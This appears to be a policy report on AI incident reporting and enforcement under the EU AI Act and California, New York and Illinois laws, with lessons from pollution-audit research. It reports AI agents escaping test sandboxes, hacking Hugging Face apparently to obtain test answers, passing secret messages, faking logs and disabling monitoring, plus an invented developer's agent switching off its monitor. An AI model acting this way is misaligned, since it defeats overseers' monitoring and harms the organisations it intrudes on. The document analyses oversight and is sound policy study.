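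The 20 or so companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules and supply detailed summaries of their training data. The AI Office wrote only to companies that had also stayed out of its informal talks, so a developer that had joined the talks could have published nothing and still received no letter. Counting the letters may therefore undercount missing summaries, and the largest developers may have been among those already in talks.

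The Commission's questions about safety were more detailed. It asked how companies protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*). It also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. So the Commission both required an answer and explained what a good one would contain.

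### Which answers the Commission can fine

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act already requires and for anything else it needs to assess whether the provider complies. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply with the request, replies with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or breaks the underlying reporting duty, for example by publishing no summary. In each case the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the same maximum fine applies.

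A company that answers a request with one sentence about "publicly available" data risks as large a fine as one that doesn't answer, which makes a vague answer less attractive as a way to avoid the penalty for silence. But the fine must be proportionate, so the Commission might well fine a company less for a vague answer than for none.

Article 101 also makes the duration of an infringement relevant to the fine, but it doesn't say whether the first year, before fines were possible, counts. If it does, a developer that has published no summary since August 2025 has been in breach for longer than it may have expected. Otherwise, waiting through that year won't increase its fine, and companies that face a similar gap between duty and enforcement in future will have less reason to comply early.

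However, a company could satisfy an information request from the Commission by sending it a full summary without publishing it. Copyright owners could not read that summary until the company also met its separate duty to publish.

### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily handed over documents about their safety practices. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews called this an investigation, but the Commission describes requests for information as a preliminary step that may lead to one.

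The incidents behind the questions had happened during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had similarly gained access to the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and testing, and so doesn't cover a model that its developer hasn't yet put on the market.

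Four members of the European Parliament read the Act the same way but drew a different conclusion. One of them, Brando Benifei, had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They said current rules do not cover "the research, testing or development phase" and that this leaves Europeans unprotected, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* They want a stronger law, but a company that wanted to resist the Commission's questions could quote them in court.

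The Commission disagrees. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Regnier has said more broadly that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

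This reading creates a problem for reporting. Suppose an unreleased agent had switched off its monitor while Tarn was testing it, but never left the company's network. Neither side's reading would clearly oblige Tarn to report this under the Act, even though a regulator would want that warning before the next agent got out. If an agent does get out, the developer is usually the first to know whether it reached anyone in Europe, which decides whether the Act applies.

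Companies may still have to answer the Commission's questions under the lawyers' reading. Article 91 covers any information the Commission needs to assess compliance, and OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe. The Commission could argue that a company's failure to contain a model in testing is relevant to how it protects the models it has already released. A company could dispute that argument, and only a court could settle the dispute.

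### A second round of questions in November

Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered the first round of safety questions and that the AI Office was analysing their replies. But it had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). She said the two companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

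In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In terms of the four levels of compliance, the companies had filed reports, and the Commission was now trying to find out whether the reports were complete and whether conduct had changed, but it still relied on the companies for the answers.

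In an open letter, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to make sure that the Commission follows up its questions with the Act's full escalation ladder. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check. (Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for stricter AI rules.)

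The AI Office needs staff and access to models to escalate enforcement, and a large fine is less of a deterrent if the office can't easily gather the evidence for it. It has around 125 staff, which Benifei says is nowhere near enough. The EU also spent months trying to get permission to test Anthropic's Mythos model, whose export the US government had restricted (Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*).

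### Did the power to fine make a difference?

The EU's power to fine developers probably made a difference on the safety questions, though the evidence is thin. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents before it could compel them to, and the Office thought these weren't enough. Both companies replied once a reply became compulsory. But nobody outside the Commission knows whether the second set was better than the first, and the Office followed up with more questions to both companies.

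On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could fine AI developers, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the hacking incidents before the news became public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The companies may have felt obliged to report, or they may have been thinking of the fines that would soon be possible. They also had little to gain from silence, because the organisations their models had broken into could have gone public themselves. There is no evidence, from before or after the Commission gained its powers, on whether developers report incidents that stay inside the company, which would be a harder test.

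Training-data summaries should allow the best before-and-after comparison, since anyone can see whether one exists. But nobody appears to have repeated Blankvoort and colleagues' search since January 2026, so it isn't clear how many more have appeared. The letters show that about 20 companies let the August deadline pass without publishing a summary or talking to the AI Office. The legal power to fine them was not enough to make them do either. They may have doubted that the Commission would use that power, or some may have been small companies that had never heard of the duty.

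The hacking incidents became public in the same few weeks that the fines became possible, which makes the effect of the fines harder to isolate. The incidents gave the Commission a reason to ask questions and made silence look worse to customers and legislators, so companies might have answered in September even without the threat of a fine. It would help to compare this with an authority that asked the same questions without the power to fine, but there isn't a close match.

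By late November, the Commission had not announced a fine or a formal investigation. Companies can't infer much from this yet, because even a determined authority could easily need more than four months to get from its first letter to a fine. They could infer more if two years passed without one.

August 2027 will provide a clearer test, because developers must then publish summaries for the models that were already on the European market in August 2025. For those models, the duty to publish and the threat of a fine will begin on the same day. If developers that published nothing for their new models in 2025 meet the deadline for their old ones, the threat of a fine will be a likely reason. They will also have had two more years to prepare, and some of the copyright lawsuits may be over, so either of those could help explain the change. A developer could also avoid the duty by withdrawing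 its older models from sale.

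## What have the reporting laws of US states produced?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 with penalties in force immediately, so frontier developers did not get a penalty-free year as they did in the EU. Within six weeks, a watchdog group had used the law to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, state officials said the law didn't require a report.

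### How SB 53 works

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that addresses ten topics, including how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The law doesn't prescribe the answers. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The company must review its framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and justify the change.

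Whenever a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must include basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put all of this in the model card or system card they publish anyway.

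The other two reports, the regular summaries of internal-use risk and the 15-day incident reports, go to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police.

A developer that learns more after reporting an incident may amend its report, but the law doesn't require it to. Suppose Tarn AI, the invented developer, had honestly reported that its agent disabled the monitor once and then discovered the other eight episodes. Unless each episode counted as a separate incident, Tarn could leave its first report unchanged.

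If a large developer breaks any of these duties, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

### What outsiders can see

| Report | Who can read it | How an outsider could tell that one is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Anyone, apart from redactions | Look on the company's website |
| Transparency report | Anyone, apart from redactions | Look for one with each new model |
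| Summary of internal-use risk | State staff with a specific need to know | No way to tell |
| Incident report | The Office of Emergency Services, and other officials who receive it | Only if the incident becomes public some other way |

Companies submit the last two confidentially through an online portal, which Cal OES describes on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The state will publish only anonymised information about incidents, so the public may never learn which companies filed these reports.

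At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. She also said it was no secret that no frontier company had met the threshold for an incident report when the law passed. Legislators therefore had reason to expect few reports at first, and a low number wouldn't show that companies were hiding anything.

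The California Legislature justified the secrecy by saying that making these reports public could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Secrecy could also make companies more candid, because an honest report does less damage if customers and competitors can't read it. But it removes the pressure companies would feel if customers could see that they hadn't reported, and it stops outsiders from comparing a report with what they know. It also doesn't fully protect the company, since the Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to other state agencies, the Legislature or the federal government.

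### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it had put in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under its framework. No earlier OpenAI model of any kind had been put in that category. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that these safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

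OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It argued that the framework required the safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI also said its tests had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, although it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on proxy tests. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, read the relevant documents and didn't think the wording was ambiguous.

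SB 53 has a good-faith exception for false statements but not for a company's failure to follow its framework, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework required. If the court found that OpenAI's safety report had materially changed the framework rather than clarified it, OpenAI would also have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. That left other developers unsure whether ambiguous wording would protect them. If they come to believe it does, they will have a reason to write their own frameworks ambiguously.

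Still, the Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had to publish its framework and a report on the model. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company chooses its own safety plan, can change it when necessary, and only has to follow it and be honest about it.

### The hack that California didn't count

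The July hack began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into computer systems. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, but hadn't told them to leave the test environment. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected the test environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI said its models were responsible (according to the public broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

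Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No one has suggested that the hack did harm on that scale.

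The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, requires no harm. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, which isn't the same as deceiving OpenAI.

According to Mission Local, METR reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like deception aimed at the developer. The state could still reasonably conclude that the episode didn't materially increase catastrophic risk, but Snow gave his view before METR published this evidence. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

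OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities about the hack. The public learned about it from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the researchers OpenAI invited in. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also didn't cover that incident or the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed.

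In July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. KQED warned at the time that other developers' silence didn't mean they'd had no such incidents. Meta and Google have since disclosed some. Some of these may have happened after July, but the absence of reports didn't reliably show how common the problem was.

In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This event may fit the law better because it resembles Tarn's case, and the exception for evaluations wouldn't obviously apply to agents doing ordinary work. The law would still cover it only if the agents had used deception and the episode showed materially increased catastrophic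 risk. If OpenAI did file a report, the public has no right to see it.

### A subpoena and a lawsuit

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI. He sued the company on 16 November. His office said that the attacks may be "just the tip of the iceberg" and that OpenAI hadn't answered detailed questions about them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

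According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI sent public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, but withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

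If Bonta is right, OpenAI answered the subpoena incompletely, even though a subpoena carries far more legal force than a letter. Members of Congress had also demanded key records from OpenAI, "to little avail," according to Mission Local. The subpoena may not have worked much better partly because a company under investigation expects its answers to become evidence against it. To address this problem, Kaplow and Shavell proposed lower penalties for companies that confess. SB 53 doesn't reduce penalties for confessing, though it does base them on the severity of the violation.

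The lawsuit doesn't seem to rely on SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and mentions no claim that OpenAI failed to file a report. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press. That could cost OpenAI much more than the maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

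So a developer can't assume that an incident carries no legal risk just because SB 53 doesn't require a report. The lawsuit shows that Attorney General Bonta is willing to take a leading developer to court. It is weaker evidence that he would sue over a missing framework or a late incident report, because he accuses OpenAI of endangering and misleading the public. A company might conclude that disclosing more about an incident makes the company easier to sue, since Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports, including the one about agents disabling monitoring.

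### Would companies have published anyway?

Even if every large developer has published a framework since January, SB 53 may have had little to do with it. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the companies covered by the law were "basically already doing these things". Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* says much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. The Legislature also wrote the rules on transparency reports so that existing system cards could satisfy them.

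Suppose there are ten large developers. Eight published a framework in 2025, and all ten do in 2026. The filing rate is 100%, but the law can have persuaded at most two companies to start publishing. It might also have kept one of the other eight from stopping, which a count of frameworks wouldn't show. Downs and his co-authors raised the same objection to treating high compliance with treaties as evidence that the treaties change behavior.

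SB 53 made the frameworks binding, which could affect what companies write in them. According to a Future of Life Institute index cited by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines. Fear of a penalty for breaking a promise could have led them to do this, but so could competition. The law doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework, and at most requires it to publish and explain the change.

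A researcher could look for SB 53's effect by comparing system cards from 2025 and 2026 with the items the law requires. The law would be a likely reason for any change if companies it covers added risk summaries they had previously left out and companies outside California's reach did not. The comparison would be most informative for developers that had published least before.

The confidential reports should show a larger effect than the public documents, because companies did not routinely send California incident reports or summaries of the risk from internal use before the law. Officials could ask whether a company had assessed that risk at all before January 2026. Outsiders can't, so they can study the law's effect only in the public documents, where it probably changed companies' behavior least.

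### California's training-data law

AB 2013, which took effect on the same day, requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data, information that companies had less reason to publish. It covers systems released since 1 January 2022 and available to Californians, and developers must post documentation again before each new release or substantial modification. The Legislature's summary of the duty includes no computing or revenue threshold, so the law can apply to far smaller companies than SB 53 does.

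The law names no enforcer and sets no penalty, so a developer might expect to get away with a vague statement or none at all. xAI still sued to block it, which suggests that the company took the demand seriously. It may have thought that a later Attorney General might enforce the law, or it may have wanted to discourage other states from passing similar ones.

Bonta's case against OpenAI makes enforcement of AB 2013 somewhat more plausible. Shen and colleagues had expected an Attorney General to enforce AB 2013 through the Unfair Competition Law, and Bonta's case relies partly on that law. But an AB 2013 case would involve very different facts, since it is easier to persuade a judge that an attack on another company was unfair to the public than that a two-paragraph description of training data was unfair.

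Only one of the two Californian laws has a named enforcer, but they also differ in how much an honest answer could harm a company, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of a penalty. If companies publish detailed frameworks and thin accounts of their training data, as they did in the EU's first year, either difference could explain it.

### What California still has to decide

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53's basic approach. Companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they claim. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, identify several choices that California still has to make about this approach, and warn that early decisions could shape how the state manages AI risk for years. (One of the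 report's writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has moved to OpenAI.)

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine which companies the law covers. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify this. Outsiders can often find a company's revenue, but they can't easily check how much computing power it used to train a model.

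California also has to decide how detailed a framework should be, and the Midas Project's complaint shows why this is difficult. A precise framework is easier to check but gives the company more ways to break the law, which gives it a reason to be vague. A minimum standard of detail would reduce that incentive, because a vague framework would then break the law too.

The third choice is how to sort information about incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. If the state lowers the reporting threshold, the office will learn about more near misses but will need people who can tell which ones matter. If the threshold is high, the office may not hear about a problem until someone has been hurt.

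Governor Gavin Newsom has moved towards a lower threshold for reporting. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September he asked state agencies how to expand reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The agencies' recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, but none of these measures binds companies yet.

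OpenAI, which opposed an earlier and stricter Californian bill in 2024, has also asked for a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise confidential information. This would make it harder for a company to have nothing to report because it never looked. OpenAI may also have a commercial motive. Disclosing its own incidents has already hurt its reputation, and the rule would make its competitors look for theirs.

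### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follow California's model. They add a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations and, in Illinois from 2028, independent audits.

Both states also require large developers to file disclosure statements. These cover only owners and contact persons, so if every large developer filed one, it would show that companies had met an easy demand.

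Opinions differ on whether more states should follow. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in states such as Michigan, but notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Under SB 53, if a federal law or guidance document sets incident-reporting standards at least as strict as California's, the state's Office of Emergency Services can let companies follow those instead, even if they then send no incident reports to California.

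## How can anyone tell whether a report is true?

California's Office of Emergency Services can read incident reports that the public can't, but it can't tell whether a report is true just by reading it. A company can mislead its reader in three ways. It can lie, as the fictional developer Tarn AI did when it reported one episode of a disabled monitor although its records showed nine. It can disclose selectively, as New York employers could by paying for a bias audit and publishing it only if they liked the result. Or it can report honestly but be wrong because it doesn't know what happened.

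A penalty for false statements might deter a company from lying, but a company that chooses which facts to report may never make a false statement. A penalty for lying also won't correct a company that believes its own inaccurate figures.

### Auditors who answer to the plants they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor could lose its licence for a false report and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements. The state's pollution regulator thought the audits were useless and barely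 reviewed them. Industry then went to court to have the audits scrapped, arguing that the regulator ignored them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
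- The auditor got a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it found.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

At plants under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but repeat measurements found only 56% within it. So at least a third of the readings reported as within the limit were false. Under the new rules the figures were 67% and 62%, so the gap was about 80% smaller. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

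The false readings clustered just below the limit. For dust and soot, auditors under the old rules reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. An official could have noticed this from the reports alone, but it wouldn't have proved fraud, because plants that clean up only as much as they must would produce the same pattern. The repeat measurements ruled out that explanation, since they showed only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

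The new rules had no significant effect on how many plants filed an audit, so a regulator that only counted filings would have missed the improvement. In the second year, 70% of plants under the new rules filed, compared with 64% of the others. In the first year, plants under the new rules were less likely to file than the others.

Plants also polluted less once their audits became more honest. About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The cuts came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest audit, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above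 the limit. Honest reports might have changed nothing if the regulator had never acted on them.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the measurements might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer.

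### American factories and the air around them

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public database in which more than 21,000 American industrial sites report the toxic chemicals they release. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Plants reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors didn't always show similar falls. A mismatch doesn't prove that a report is false, because monitors also pick up pollution from other sources and the weather affects their readings.

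Marchi and Hamilton also tested the numbers themselves, using Benford's law. In many large sets of figures that range from very small to very large, the share that begins with the digit *d* is

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

When plants report their emissions accurately, about 30% of the figures should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. This is because a plant's emissions must double to get from 100 pounds to 200, but rise only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000. Figures that people invent or guess often don't follow this pattern. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, didn't follow it either, and Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants weren't reporting accurate estimates.

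Later research is somewhat more reassuring. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that the lead figures became more accurate, possibly because plants had invested to meet a new rule. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) examined total releases from 7,684 sites in areas with a history of floods. The totals fitted Benford's law, which the paper takes as a sign that errors and manipulation aren't widespread. But a problem with one chemical might not show up in the totals, and the paper didn't compare them with air monitor readings. The test also can't detect a uniform lie, because the first digits would still fit if every plant halved its true figure.

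A regulator that reads such reports without checking them could therefore credit its programme with a larger fall in pollution than actually occurred. Digit tests are a cheap way to decide where to send an inspector, but they need thousands of numbers, so they would be useless on the handful of incident reports an AI developer might file in a year.

Companies can also revise their figures later. The Colorado Sun (2021) reported that environmental campaigners in Colorado were so angry about revisions by large emitters that they decided to remove the emissions thresholds from a bill they supported. If a law applies only above a threshold and a company supplies its own figure, the company can influence whether the law covers it. The computing thresholds in AI laws have the same weakness.

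### When the company doesn't know

An inaccurate report can make a company look worse than it is. From 2016 to 2019, a Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing thousands of pounds of chromium compounds, some of which cause cancer, into the air. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that the true amount was far smaller. Boeing had counted the chromium it bought and forgotten that most of it stayed on the aircraft or in the plant's filters. EPA staff had asked the plant whether certain figures were accurate, the plant had said yes, and the agency had apparently not checked further.

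ProPublica then contacted the 200 sites that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% admitted errors, many of them trivial, such as a number in the wrong box. So asking again can correct honest mistakes, although ProPublica notes that companies are much more willing to correct figures that overstate their pollution than figures that understate it. Oregon's own regulator used a better method, which was to make each plant show the calculations behind its figures and then check them. Its records for Boeing were right.

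The EPA had less reason to look closely, because it almost always punishes companies over the inventory for failing to report rather than for reporting wrongly. This rewards a company for sending in any number, even a wrong one.

AI developers have a harder version of Boeing's problem, because their agents can act without anyone at the company noticing. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the government in September. If those dates are right, a strict deadline could have shortened the delay after August, but no reporting duty could have produced a report earlier, because OpenAI didn't yet know what its agent had done.

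The European Commission has had the same problem and learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, Virkkunen said companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic had also had incidents.

Counting incident reports can therefore make a careless company look safer than a careful one. Suppose Tarn's agents get around its controls 20 times in a year and Tarn notices 10% of the episodes, so it honestly reports two. A competitor has only five episodes but notices 80% of them, so it reports four. A regulator that compares only the reports would conclude that Tarn is safer, even though it had four times as many episodes.

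To interpret the counts, the regulator needs to know how good each company is at finding episodes. It could ask how much of its agents' activity a company reviews, and by what method. It could also stage harmless episodes without telling the monitoring team and count how many the team reports. If Tarn's team caught two out of 20, its two real reports would suggest that it had missed many other episodes. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the person paid to monitor it reports the change.

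### Who could check an AI developer?

The table compares four possible checks. Capture means that a checker comes to serve the company it is supposed to check.

| Check | What it can detect | Who pays | How it can fail or be captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 | A company that doesn't follow its own safety framework, or omits required items from its published reports | The developer | The auditor wants next year's contract |
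| Embedded evaluators | Incidents and test results the company left out; poor monitoring | The developer or the evaluator's funders | The company can withdraw access; evaluators may come to identify with its staff |
| Regulators' own tests | Dangerous capabilities; published test results that don't hold up | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Officials depend on the company for access and may want jobs in the industry |
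| Whistleblowers | Lies and omissions that staff know about | Often the whistleblower, in legal bills and a damaged career | Fear of retaliation, or a financial stake in the company |

According to METR, Illinois will require audits from 2028. Auditors must understand frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer they audit, and their fees can't depend on what they find. Their report must explain any material departures from the law's framework requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of getting it.

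These rules stop a developer from paying extra for a good result, but the developer can still choose a different auditor next year. METR's summary mentions no random assignment, central fund or repeat checks, which were the main features of the Gujarat reform. Illinois could add some of them. It will charge large developers a share of the cost of running the law, so it could pay auditors from a similar fee. Assigning auditors at random every year would be wasteful if each needed months to understand a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

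The audit also covers only the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor could approve Tarn's paperwork without comparing its incident report with its logs, unless Tarn's framework made specific promises about incidents. The developer must supply whatever the auditor reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies.

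An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period but belongs to an outside organisation. OpenAI's November agreements with four research groups, some of which will be able to see its monitoring systems, are a step towards this. The EU's Code of Practice provides for shorter visits. Its signatories should give independent evaluators at least 20 business days of access to each new frontier model before release, but can skip this if the model is at least as safe as an existing one.

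A visiting evaluator could find out what Tarn's model can do, but probably wouldn't come across the February message in which an engineer flagged the disabled monitor. An evaluator embedded in the company for months might. They could also discover how much the company fails to notice, which none of the other three checks does well. They would need permission to report their findings directly to an authority, since otherwise the company could keep them to itself.

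A regulator can test a released model without relying on the developer's account of it, but those tests won't reveal what an agent did inside the company last March. According to Uuk, November's open letter to EU leaders called for the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about computing power as well as their test results. Public inspectors aren't automatically more reliable than private ones. Gujarat introduced its audits in 1996 because people thought the state's own inspections had failed.

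An employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a report leaves something out, and California protects two groups of whistleblowers. Staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks are protected when they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees in the state are protected when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation. So an engineer at Tarn outside the safety staff would be protected for revealing that its incident report was false, but less protected for warning that the agent was dangerous. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the law narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

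Illinois goes further by banning retaliation for any good-faith disclosure of a violation. METR notes that this provision doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so it may cover an employee who goes to the press. In Europe, staff can contact the AI Office through an online tool, and those whose contracts fall under EU law have enforceable protection. But even with legal protection, an engineer may doubt that another developer would hire someone who had reported a previous employer.

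## How much enforcement turns a repeated demand into compliance?

An authority that finds a gap in a company's report can fine the company immediately or ask for the missing information. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that it should usually ask first, but that this works only if the company knows what will happen if it doesn't comply.

### Persuasion with a threat behind it

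Ayres and Braithwaite pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator deals with most companies by explaining and persuading. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a fine, then prosecution, and at the top, takes away the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

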